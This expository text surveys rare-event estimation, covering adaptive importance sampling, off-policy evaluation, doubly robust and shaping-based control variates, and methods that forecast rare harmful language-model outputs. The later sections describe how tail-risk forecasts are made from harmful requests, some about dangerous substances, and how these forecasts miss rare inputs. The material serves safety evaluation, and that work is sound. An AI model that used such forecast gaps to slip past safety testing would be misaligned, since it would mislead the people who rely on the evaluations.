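The algorithm that Frank and colleagues proposed sets the event's rate automatically while estimating a policy's value. It assumes that the experimenter knows the true probability $\varepsilon(s)$ of the rare event in each state and which states count as rare, and has a simulator whose one adjustable setting is the event's rate. The experimenter doesn't need to know what the event leads to or how the system behaves normally. As before, $f$ denotes the normal dynamics and $g$ the unusual ones. The algorithm runs as follows.

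1. Set the simulated rate $\hat\varepsilon(s)$ to one half in every state and start from any value estimates.
2. At each step, take an action from the policy, then trigger the event with probability $\hat\varepsilon(s)$. Draw the next state $s'$ from $g$ if the event happens and from $f$ if it doesn't.
3. Compute the weight, which is $\varepsilon(s)/\hat\varepsilon(s)$ after an event and $(1-\varepsilon(s))/(1-\hat\varepsilon(s))$ otherwise.
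4. Make a TD correction with a weighted target, moving $\hat V(s)$ towards $w\,[r + \gamma \hat V(s')]$. Recently visited states get part of the same correction.
5. Update one of two running averages. $T(s)$ averages $\varepsilon(s)[r + \gamma \hat V(s')]$ over the rare steps, and $U(s)$ averages $(1-\varepsilon(s))[r + \gamma \hat V(s')]$ over the normal ones.
6. Set the new rate to $|T(s)|/(|T(s)| + |U(s)|)$, but keep it between a small number $\delta$ and $1-\delta$.

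$T$ and $U$ are the contributions of the rare and normal steps to the state's value, so the simulator triggers the event in proportion to how much of the value depends on it. For the risky option, $T$ settles at −1 and $U$ at 0.999, which gives the ideal rate of about one half. Frank and colleagues prove that the value estimates converge to the true values if each state has its own estimate, under a mild condition on how the states connect.

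The rule has a weakness when an event's consequences vary. If an event is equally likely to bring a gain or a loss of 1,000, $T$ is zero and the simulated rate drops to $\delta$, even though the event causes nearly all the noise. Minimising the variance would require comparing root mean squares instead of means.

The first test used random chains with ten regular states and one rare state, which the system entered with probability 0.001 at each step. Ordinary moves earned a reward of about 1, and entering the rare state earned about 10,000. Frank and colleagues compared their algorithm with ordinary TD and with an older method, ASA, which must know and be able to change every transition probability. They gave TD 2,300 real steps for every step of the other two, enough for a 90% chance of at least one rare event. Over 70 runs, the new algorithm's error was almost indistinguishable from ASA's,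 and both beat TD.

The second test was the tree version of the ten-city telecommunications network. Each episode covered ten simulated years, and a linear formula with 271 features estimated the values. The algorithm settled on a failure probability of 0.155 per day for the network as a whole, so each link failed about every 54 days instead of every four years. Its estimate converged quickly. TD eventually reached the same value, but slowly and with a lot of noise. Slow convergence matters here because each simulated day requires recomputing the traffic's routes.

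The network example also shows how much the estimate depends on knowing $\varepsilon$. Frank and colleagues put the true probability of a failure somewhere in the network at 0.00896 per day, but nine links that each fail once in 1,460 days give about 0.0061. Since $\varepsilon$ multiplies every rare step, using the higher number for a network with the lower rate would overstate the cost of failures by nearly half, and more simulation wouldn't reveal the mistake. Frank and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could learn $\varepsilon$ from data but expect this to be difficult, and the data would contain few examples of a rare event.

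### Learning which starts are dangerous from weaker agents

A trained robot may fall because it started from certain poses, rather than because of an outside event that testers could make more frequent. Nobody knows which poses lead to falls, so Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure $f(x)$ from the starting condition $x$, and used it to decide which starting conditions to test.

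If the predictor is accurate, the best choice is to sample starts in proportion to $p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$. The square root comes from the part of the variance that depends on $q$,

$$\sum_x \frac{p(x)^2 f(x)}{q(x)}$$

which is smallest when $q$ is proportional to $p\sqrt{f}$. A start with a 4% chance of failure is 400 times as dangerous as one with a 0.01% chance, but the tester should oversample it only 20 times as much. The reason is that most runs from the dangerous start end well too, so the noise from luck remains. If the start fully determined the outcome, $f$ would be 0 or 1, the square root would make no difference, and the formula would reduce to the zero-variance distribution.

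Training the predictor is the hard part. After fewer than 300,000 episodes of training, the simulated humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, which left too few falls to learn from. Earlier versions of the agent had fallen far more often, so Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on the data that already existed from those versions. They gave it the starting condition, the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions.

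This works if weak and strong versions fail in related ways. Suppose the chance of failure is $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ describes how difficult the start $x$ is and $h$ how fragile version $\theta$ is. Failures by weak versions are enough to learn $g$. The estimate of $h$ for the strongest version may be far off, but that error multiplies $f$ by the same constant for every start, so it doesn't change the sampling distribution.

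Testing then uses rejection sampling. The tester draws a start from the natural distribution, accepts it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and runs the agent only on accepted starts. Each failure is weighted by $1/\sqrt{f(x)}$. The final scaling factor is the average of $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over many starts, which the tester can compute without running the agent.

The table gives the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three, 95% of the time.

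| Task | Plain random testing | Guided by the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

For the humanoid, this is a 34-fold reduction. Finding just one failure took about 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing. The larger reduction makes sense because a search can concentrate on a single weakness, whereas an estimate has to include every kind of failure. Using the estimator to choose among the 50 humanoid versions also led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using random testing.

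Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor gives low scores to dangerous starts, the estimate is noisy and usually too low. They expect a predictor trained on weak agents to give scores that are too high rather than too low, and for the humanoid they used a design that gives unfamiliar starts a higher score. They also suggest running plain tests in parallel and using those results if they contain several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing. But this would still miss a new kind of failure that appears only in the final agent and is too rare for the parallel tests. In their experiments they could check the answers against millions of plain simulated episodes, which is impossible for a physical robot.

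### Learning what to do at every step

Uesato and colleagues chose only how an episode starts. Corso and colleagues also controlled the random disturbances during the episode, such as pushes on a pendulum that a controller is meant to keep upright. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the natural probability of push $a$ in state $s$ and $q(a \mid s)$ is its probability in the altered simulation, the episode's weight is the product of $\pi(a \mid s)/q(a \mid s)$ over all steps. The probabilities of everything else cancel, so the experimenter can treat the rest of the simulator as a black box.

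When the push determines the next state, the zero-variance distribution has a simple form:

$$q^*(a \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Here $V(s)$ is the chance of an eventual failure from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is that chance after push $a$. A push that doubles the chance of failure should be twice as common in the simulation as in nature.

Corso and colleagues approach this target in two ways. One adjusts $q$ directly to make observed failures more probable, with each failure multiplied by its importance weight. This resembles policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning. The other uses TD to estimate $Q$ and then fits $q$ to the formula. To get around the shortage of failures, both start by treating the worst-scoring fraction of episodes as failures, then tighten that standard as $q$ improves. This requires a graded score of how close an episode came to failing, which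 Uesato and colleagues didn't have because their outcomes were only yes-or-no.

The pendulum could fall to the left or to the right. With continuous pushes it fell about twice in 100,000 episodes, so 50,000 plain episodes contain about one fall. The table shows the size of the error after 50,000 episodes, relative to the reference value and averaged over ten runs. The cross-entropy method is an older technique that learns pushes without using the pendulum's state.

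| Method | One sampling distribution | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct average | 103% | – | – |
| Cross-entropy method | 52% | 25% | 34% |
| Policy-gradient method | 51% | 10% | 14% |
| Value-based method | 56% | 30% | 34% |

With one sampling distribution, the policy-gradient method's estimates were too low by 51% on average. The standard deviation between runs was only 2 percentage points, so repeating the run would have made the estimate look reliable despite the bias. The method had usually found one direction of fall and missed the other. With two distributions, each specialised in one direction and the bias almost disappeared.

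The best results may be more accurate than they appear, because the reference value they were compared with has a relative error of about 10%. It came from 5 million plain episodes, which contain about 100 falls. In the version with discrete pushes, all ten runs of the best method apparently came out above the reference, possibly because the reference was too low.

Defensive sampling did not improve the results, probably because the pendulum almost never fell under the natural distribution. The test problem was small, with 20 time steps, and in early trials both methods failed when each disturbance had many dimensions.

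Later research has focused on that limit. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that the variance grows roughly exponentially with the number of dimensions unless the sampling distribution is well designed. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) addresses this by assuming that failures depend on a few combinations of the variables, which leaves far fewer parameters to learn. Its test problems include a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground.

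### Logged data and multiplying weights

A hospital that wants to evaluate a new treatment policy has to estimate the policy's value from episodes logged under the old one, which is called off-policy evaluation. The mathematics is the same as before, but the old policy has already determined the sampling distribution, so the hospital can't choose one that makes deaths more common in the data.

Call the logging policy $\pi_b$ and the policy under evaluation $\pi_e$. The patient's responses have the same probabilities under both, so they cancel, and the weight up to step $t$ is

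$$W_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi_e(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_b(a_k \mid s_k)}$$

Correcting logged data with weights is valid only if the logging policy sometimes took every action that the new policy might take and the evaluator knows the logging probabilities.

Multiplying the ratios from each step makes these weights extremely uneven. Suppose the logging policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the new policy takes the first one 80% of the time. Each step multiplies the weight by 1.6 or 0.4. After $T$ steps, the average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is $1.36^T$. The table shows the effect on 10,000 episodes that all return exactly 1, so the correct estimate is 1 and any error comes from the weights.

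| Steps per episode | Typical weight | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.00001 | 22 |

At 50 steps, nearly every episode has a negligible weight and a tiny number have enormous ones. Large weights are now rare outcomes themselves. A sample of episodes usually misses them, so the estimate is usually far too low, just as a jackpot option usually looks worthless because the sample contains no jackpot.

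Weighting each reward only by the steps that led up to it reduces the problem. This per-step estimator averages

$$Y = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, W_t\, r_t$$

over the episodes. It remains unbiased because later actions can't influence an earlier reward. But if the only reward comes at the end, it still has the weight of the entire episode, and the improvement disappears. In a test with sparse rewards in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the two versions had identical errors.

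### Doubly robust estimates when almost every target is zero

A control variate is a quantity with a known mean that goes up and down with the noise in an estimate. Adding a suitable multiple of it cancels some of that noise, and because the evaluator knows its mean, the expected value doesn't change. If $C$ has mean zero, the best multiple is

$$\lambda^* = -\frac{\text{Cov}(Y, C)}{\text{Var}(C)}$$

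and the variance falls to $1-\rho^2$ of its original size, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $Y$ and $C$.

The doubly robust estimator builds its control variate from a model $\hat Q(s,a)$ of the return to expect after each action. It averages

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \Big[ W_t\, r_t - \big(W_t\,\hat Q(s_t,a_t) - W_{t-1}\,\hat V(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $W_{-1} = 1$ and $\hat V(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q(s,a)$ over the new policy's actions. The term in round brackets has mean zero whatever the model, so with known logging probabilities even a poor model causes no bias. A good model absorbs most of the return and leaves the large weights with little to multiply.

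A good model is difficult to learn from rare successes. If ten of 10,000 episodes end in success with a reward of 1, and each episode has 50 steps, only ten of the 500,000 steps have a nonzero reward. A model that predicts zero everywhere has a mean squared error of only 0.00002, but its control variate is also zero, so the doubly robust estimate is the same as the per-step one. A model that overfits the ten successes can be worse, because large weights then multiply its mistakes. Parbhoo, Gottesman and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Shaping Control Variates for Off-Policy Evaluation*, give this as a reason for avoiding models of the return when rewards are sparse.

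Sparse rewards alone don't have to cause this failure. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* includes a comparison on a four-step task with at most 256 episodes. The doubly robust estimator had a relative mean squared error of 0.000009 when its model came from a TD-style method, compared with 4.8 for plain weighting. With two less suitable ways of fitting the model, the doubly robust error was 0.79 and 2.2. The task was short and small enough for a learner to pass the final reward back to every earlier state, which isn't the case for a long task with ten successes.

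### Potential-based shaping

An alternative comes from reward shaping, which speeds up training by adding artificial rewards, such as a small bonus for each step towards the exit of a maze. Badly chosen bonuses change which policy is best. If a learner earns a bonus for approaching the exit and loses nothing for moving away, it can collect a high total reward by walking back and forth forever.

Potential-based shaping avoids this. It gives every state a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds

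$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Whatever the learner gains by approaching the exit, it pays back by moving away. Over a whole episode the intermediate potentials cancel in pairs, in what mathematicians call a telescoping sum:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and potentials of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and finally 0, the added rewards are 0.3, 0.3 and −0.8. They sum to −0.2, the negative of the starting state's potential.

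If the potential is zero at the end of every episode, shaping therefore shifts the value of every policy from a given start by the same amount and can't change how the policies rank. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that condition for episodes of finite length. Without it, a policy could gain by finishing in a failure state that has a high potential. When the condition holds, inaccurate potentials can slow learning, but they can't make a worse policy optimal.

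### Shaping terms as control variates

In logged data, each shaping term carries the weight $W_t$, so the sum telescopes only on average, not exactly within each episode. With $\Phi(s_T) = 0$, the weighted sum has mean $-\Phi(s_0)$ from a given start. The uneven weights that add noise to the estimated return also add noise to this sum, so the sum can cancel some of the noise in the return. Every episode passes through states with potentials, even if it never earns a reward.

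Parbhoo and colleagues added these terms to the per-step estimator and chose the potentials to minimise its variance. On a 3-by-4 grid where the only reward was 50 for reaching the goal, their estimator had a lower error than weighting alone or doubly robust estimates. When nearly every step gave a reward, its error was about the same as that of the best doubly robust version. Their theorem is that the estimator is unbiased for the *shaped* value. If the final potential is zero, this differs from the original value by $\Phi(s_0)$, which a user has to add back.

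Majumdar, Doshi-Velez and Parbhoo, in *Reward-Shaping Control Variates for Off-Policy Evaluation Under Sparse Rewards*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, treat each step's shaping term as a separate control variate:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[Y^{(n)} + \lambda^{\top}\tilde C^{(n)}\Big], \qquad C_t = \gamma^t\, W_t\,\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big]$$

$Y$ is the per-step weighted return, and $\tilde C$ is the list of shaping terms with their means subtracted. The multipliers that minimize the variance are $\lambda^* = -\Sigma_{CC}^{-1}\Sigma_{CY}$, where $\Sigma_{CC}$ contains the covariances among the shaping terms and $\Sigma_{CY}$ contains their covariances with $Y$. They reduce the variance by $\Sigma_{CY}^{\top}\Sigma_{CC}^{-1}\Sigma_{CY}$, and the method chooses the potentials $\Phi$ to maximize this reduction. To avoid evaluating the potentials on the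 episodes used to learn them, it learns $\Phi$ and $\lambda$ on one part of the log, computes the estimate on the other, and averages the estimates over several splits.

Majumdar and colleagues tested the estimator on artificial chains, a cancer simulator, stock trading and a benchmark for treating sepsis in intensive care. They report that it consistently beat doubly robust estimates when rewards were sparse, and that a hybrid of the two did best overall. On the sepsis benchmark, they report errors three to four orders of magnitude lower than those of standard methods.

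That is a remarkable number, and it probably doesn't carry over to rare outcomes. In the public ICU-Sepsis simulator, which is presumably the one they used, the only reward is 1 for a patient who survives. Even random treatment keeps about 78% of patients alive. The reward is sparse but the outcome is common, so most of the noise comes from the weights, and this is the noise that shaping terms cancel best. If nothing in the states predicts who will succeed and the weights are very uneven, shaping terms can remove a share of the variance roughly equal to the success rate. That is most of it when 88% succeed, and a tenth of a percent when one in 1,000 does. Removing more requires potentials that predict success. (Even at 88%, this would be only about an eightfold reduction. A thousandfold one would need shaping terms that account for 99.9% of the variance, so the choice of standard methods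 for the comparison may matter a lot.)

Learning such potentials requires successes in the data. Majumdar and colleagues describe the method as drawing on every trajectory, and it needs no additional reward labels, but it chooses $\Phi$ by how well the shaping terms track the weighted returns. If the part of the log used for fitting has no successes, those returns are all zero, so every choice of $\Phi$ scores the same and the best multipliers are also zero.

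Separate multipliers require the mean of each shaping term, but the evaluator knows only the mean of their plain sum. If the evaluator estimates the means from the same episodes, the centred terms average to exactly zero and the estimate reduces to the mean of $Y$. Taking the means from the other parts of the log gives the same cancellation once the evaluator averages over equal splits, if the potentials and multipliers are the same in each. Leaving out the centring, as the last step of the algorithm on their conference poster does, would bias the estimate. A safe choice is to use one multiplier for the whole sum, since adding $\Phi(s_0)$ to the sum gives it a mean of exactly zero.

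Majumdar and colleagues also caution that the reduction in variance comes mostly from steps near the final reward, and that in long episodes the uneven weights make the learned potentials hard to interpret.

### Accepting some bias to tame the weights

If the potential is the same constant $c$ everywhere except at the end, and $\gamma = 1$, all the shaping terms vanish except the last, leaving the control variate $c\,(1 - W)$, where $W$ is the weight of the whole episode. This control variate works because the weights should average 1, so any departure from 1 in the data is noise that the evaluator can see. The constant $c$ is called a baseline.

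The self-normalised estimator uses the same fact by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of episodes:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i W_i\,G_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

The result always lies between the smallest and largest observed returns, so a few huge weights can't produce an impossible value. If every episode returns 1, the estimate is 1. The estimate is biased, but the bias shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With a single episode, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's return under the old policy.

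Self-normalising doesn't always reduce the error. For the event whose probability was raised from 0.001 to 0.5, it doubles the relative error over 1,000 episodes from about 3% to 6%, because the total weight depends almost entirely on how many ordinary episodes the sample contains. In large samples, self-normalising behaves like an additive baseline equal to the true value, which is rarely the best baseline. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that the best additive baseline has a mean squared error at least as low as self-normalising does in large samples. Gupta, Jeunen and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Baseline Corrections for Off-Policy Contextual Bandits*, had earlier put both kinds of correction into one framework for learning policies. The large-sample condition matters because an evaluator has to estimate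 the best baseline from the same few informative episodes.

The log-sum-exponential estimator shrinks large weighted returns instead:

$$\hat V_{\text{LSE}} = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\kappa W_i G_i}\right)$$

When returns are never negative, each exponential lies between 0 and 1, so one very large weighted return can't dominate the sum. As $\kappa$ approaches zero, the formula becomes the plain weighted average. For small $\kappa$, the bias is roughly $-\kappa/2$ times the variance of the weighted returns, so it is largest in magnitude when the weights make those returns vary most.

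To compare the three, suppose the old policy took a certain action 1% of the time and the new one takes it 50% of the time. The action returns 1 and anything else returns 0, so the new policy's value is 0.5. Each logged use of the action has a weight of 50.

| Estimator | Bias, 100 episodes | Standard deviation | Total error (root mean square) | Total error, 10,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
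| Plain weighting | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Self-normalised | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| Log-sum-exponential, $\kappa = 0.02$ | −0.18 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

With 100 episodes, the self-normalised and log-sum-exponential estimators are both biased but beat plain weighting. With 10,000, the self-normalised estimator has lost nearly all of its bias, while the log-sum-exponential estimator keeps its bias and is the worst of the three, so its user has to reduce $\kappa$ as the data grow. In this form, it also handles rare losses poorly, because a large negative return makes the exponential huge instead of small. An evaluator would have to reverse the sign of the returns, which makes the estimate err on the optimistic side.

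In about 37% of logs with 100 episodes, the old policy never took the action at all. All three estimators then give zero.

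## Estimating the chance of failures that have not been seen

Reweighting can't estimate the probability of failure from a log that contains no failures, and the rule of three gives only an upper limit on that probability. The absence of failures is very weak evidence of how far the true probability is below the limit.

A sharper estimate needs a graded measure of how close each episode came to failing, and an assumption that connects near misses to failures nobody has seen. The data can't fully test that assumption because they contain none of those failures.

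### From the riskiest queries to deployment scale

Language models generate text partly by chance, so a request that is refused once may get a harmful answer on another try. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several models on a set of harmful requests. One model with 8 billion parameters complied with 1.6% of them when it gave only its most probable answer. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

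Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, base a forecast on these small probabilities. They define a query's elicitation probability $p$ as the chance that a single answer shows the unwanted behaviour. For one specific answer, they can calculate $p$ from the model's own word probabilities, without waiting for the answer to occur. They then convert it to a score that rises with $p$:

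$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The method assumes that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit $a$ and $b$ by least squares to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. Setting $S = 1/n$ gives the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, which is the forecast for the worst of $n$ queries:

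$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

(The minus sign before $b$ in the published formula must be a mistake.) The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of many random draws approaches one of three families, and for the Gumbel family the line is straight in the tail. Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect that family here, by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, but the case for it is mainly empirical.

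Suppose a developer tests 999 queries and none produces a harmful answer. If the queries are ranked from most to least risky, the usual estimate is that a fraction $i/1{,}000$ of queries are at least as risky as the one ranked $i$. The table shows four of the ten riskiest queries, with invented numbers that lie exactly on a line.

| Rank | Estimated share | Elicitation probability | $\psi$ | $\ln S$ |
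|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0001 | −2.220 | −6.908 |
| 2 | 1 in 500 | 0.00003 | −2.342 | −6.215 |
| 5 | 1 in 200 | 0.000005 | −2.504 | −5.298 |
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 0.000001 | −2.626 | −4.605 |

The fit gives $a = -5.68$ and $b = -19.5$. For 100,000 queries the forecast score is −1.41, which corresponds to $p = 0.017$. The worst query in deployment should therefore produce a harmful answer about one time in 60, compared with one time in 10,000 for the worst query in testing. The calculation is easier to follow in powers of ten. Going from one query in 100 to one in 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold steps, to one in 100,000, shrink it by a third each time, to 1.78, and $10^{-1.78}$ is 0.017.

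The risks from many moderately risky queries also add up. If the model answers each of the 100,000 queries once, the fitted tail implies about a 10% chance of at least one harmful answer.

Ten scores are too few to estimate a slope precisely. Even if the true tail is perfectly straight, the estimate of how fast scores rise with rarity could easily be off by a third, which would put the forecast for the worst query anywhere from 0.5% to 4.4%.

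### How well the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They divided the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, then used each evaluation set to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a deployment set. One forecasting method fits a line to the ten highest scores, while the alternative, a log-normal method, fits a normal distribution to all the scores. The log-normal method assumes that the scores of ordinary queries can be used to predict the highest scores.

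The table gives the mean error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Tail fit | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail fit is better throughout, but an error of 1.7 means a forecast is off by a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the tail fit's forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If that share covers all their settings, as it appears to, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Going from 100 evaluation queries to 1,000 reduced the tail fit's mean error by 0.68, compared with 0.08 for the log-normal method.

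The log-normal method's estimates were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the tail fit. The tail of a normal distribution thins out increasingly fast, so each tenfold increase in queries raises the highest score by less than the previous one did. In the worked example, a normal curve through the scores for one query in 100 and one in 1,000 gives 0.7% for the worst of 100,000, less than half the 1.7% from the straight line. These small errors become enormous when we estimate how many queries exceed a high threshold, which is why the second row of the table is so lopsided.

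In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities by sampling answers repeatedly and checking them for useful information. The mean error was 0.17. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, but Angell and colleagues need 10 to 20 times fewer samples because they sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model and weight the answers.

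All these tests drew the evaluation and deployment queries from the same source. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording can change a query's risk by several orders of magnitude, so a change in how people phrase their requests could matter as much as a change in how many they send.

### Where the straight line fails

Suppose one query in 20,000 has an unusual feature, such as being in a rare language, that makes the model fail half the time. A sample of 999 queries has a 95% chance of containing none. The ten highest scores are then the same as before and still lie exactly on a line, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is still 1.7%. But about five of those 100,000 queries will have the feature, so the worst query's true chance of failure is 50%, and the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 90% instead of 10%. In the 5% of samples that do contain such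 a query, its score tilts the fitted line so much that the forecast rises to 99.9%.

The line can also bend even if no new kind of query appears. Suppose it holds up to one query in 10,000, and after that each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by two thirds instead of one third. The worst of 100,000 queries then has an elicitation probability of 13%, almost eight times the forecast. If the risk instead levels off beyond that point, the forecast is almost eight times too high. The 999 evaluation queries can look the same in both cases.

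*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) mathematically separates three sources of error in the forecast. A tail that bends can raise or lower the forecast, while a rare kind of input missing from the evaluation set lowers it. Random noise is present even when the line is straight, and with ten scores it raises the forecast on average. This happens because the method places the highest of $M$ scores at a rarity of one in $M+1$, but on a logarithmic scale its real rarity is greater on average, so scores seem to rise faster with rarity than they do. This bias probably explains some of the overestimates that Jones and colleagues found.

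On real user prompts, the errors went in the opposite direction. Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that a model's answer begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, a forecast fitted to 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for a deployment set of 2,050. The extrapolation was only about eightfold, so this failure seems more worrying than the errors in the earlier tests.

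If the scores on common inputs contain little information about rare ones, fitting a better curve to them won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. They repeatedly split the training inputs into a small set and a large one, forecast the large set's highest scores from the small set, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error on new inputs about 60-fold. The method presumably requires training inputs that include the rare kinds, so developers would still have to find those before training.

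### Checking a forecast

A developer can check the method on held-out data. With 100,000 scored queries, they can fit the line to a random 1,000, forecast the rest, and repeat this over many splits. Each split also tests the forecast at every smaller scale, because, as Schwarzer and Niekum note, the $j$-th highest of $N$ scores is comparable to the highest of $N/j$. In the worked example, the tenth-highest of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 0.002. A much higher value would show that the line had already failed by the one-in-10,000 level.

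The developer should examine each rank separately, because an average error can hide a bend away from the line among the highest scores. The share of forecasts that are too low matters as much as the typical size of the errors. The check can't detect the effect of a feature that is missing from the data. A feature found in one query in a million has a 90% chance of being absent from all 100,000 queries, in which case no split will reveal its effect. After release, the developer can keep comparing the highest scores from real queries with the line.

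### Using the model's internal workings

The tail fit uses only the scores of queries that someone has sampled. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, also use the network that produces the outputs. Their task, low-probability estimation, is to estimate how often a model's output will have some property when the inputs come from an exactly specified distribution. They tested a simple property, that the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) is one particular token. They chose tokens whose probability of being the top choice was between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. To find the true probabilities, they ran the model 4.3 billion times.

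One of the two approaches compared is importance sampling over inputs, which searches for inputs that produce the target token and uses weights to correct for the search. It assumes that the search will find the inputs that account for most of the token's probability. One version adjusts each input position separately, and the other takes a random walk through whole inputs.

The other approach, activation extrapolation, can estimate the probability without any input that produces the target. It records the model's activations (the numbers inside the network) just before the model chooses a token. The main version splits each set of activations into two parts and combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. Combining the parts from 65,000 real runs gives about 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, and the estimate is the share of these that produce the target.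 This method assumes the two parts are independent.

Suppose the target requires an unusual value in both parts, and each unusual value has a probability of one in 10,000. The real runs contain about six or seven of each and almost certainly no run with both. If the parts are independent, recombining them gives the correct probability, one in 100 million. If one unusual value makes the other 100 times more likely, the true probability is one in a million, so the estimate is 100 times too low. The real runs would probably not reveal this error, because there is still a 94% chance that none of them has both values.

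Importance sampling was more accurate in Wu and Hilton's tests. The recombination method remained less accurate even with far more runs, so its independence assumption was the main problem. But searching for a failure can be hopeless even when its probability is easy to estimate. If a model computes a cryptographic hash, which is designed to be impossible to reverse, no practical search will find an input that produces a chosen output, even though treating the outputs as random gives the right probability.

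### A new method and a different ranking

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces recombination with a step-by-step method. It multiplies several moderate probabilities to get a tiny one, like the ten-step staircase in the discussion of temporal-difference learning.

1. Start with 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary inputs, and score each by how far the target token is from being the model's top choice.
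2. Set a threshold that about 40% of them reach, discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are 2,000 again.
3. Move each copy around at random, rejecting any move that falls below the threshold and favouring activations that are plausible under a fitted distribution.
4. Repeat until the target token is the top choice, then multiply the surviving shares.

Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds. The estimate now relies on the fitted distribution being accurate far beyond the recorded activations. Parulekar and Liu tested this with 12 target tokens on inputs made of hexadecimal characters. One of the 12 estimates was at least 1,000 times too low with their standard heavy-tailed distribution, compared with 11 when they used a normal distribution. Some of the activations the method reaches may also not correspond to any possible input.

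Their change to the evaluation matters at least as much. Wu and Hilton scored an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ by

$$\frac{p}{\hat p} - \ln\frac{p}{\hat p} - 1$$

A tenfold underestimate costs 6.7, a tenfold overestimate costs 1.4, and an estimate of zero costs infinity. To avoid the infinity, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu object that nobody has those probabilities in practice. Their own loss needs no such adjustment:

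$$\int_p^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite when a probability is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much more heavily underestimates are penalized than overestimates. When the results are weighted so that equal relative errors count about equally, $\alpha = 1.5$ penalizes underestimates and overestimates equally, and $\alpha = 2$ is close to Wu and Hilton's loss. The table shows average losses on the largest of the three models. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same column are comparable.

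| Method | Adjusted estimates, original loss | Unadjusted, $\alpha = 1.5$ | Unadjusted, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by random walk | 1.5 | 380 | 279,000 |
| Search by position | 1.9 | 707 | 538,000 |
| Recombined activations | 2.2 | 47 | 857 |
| Gradual climb | – | 28 | 4,547 |

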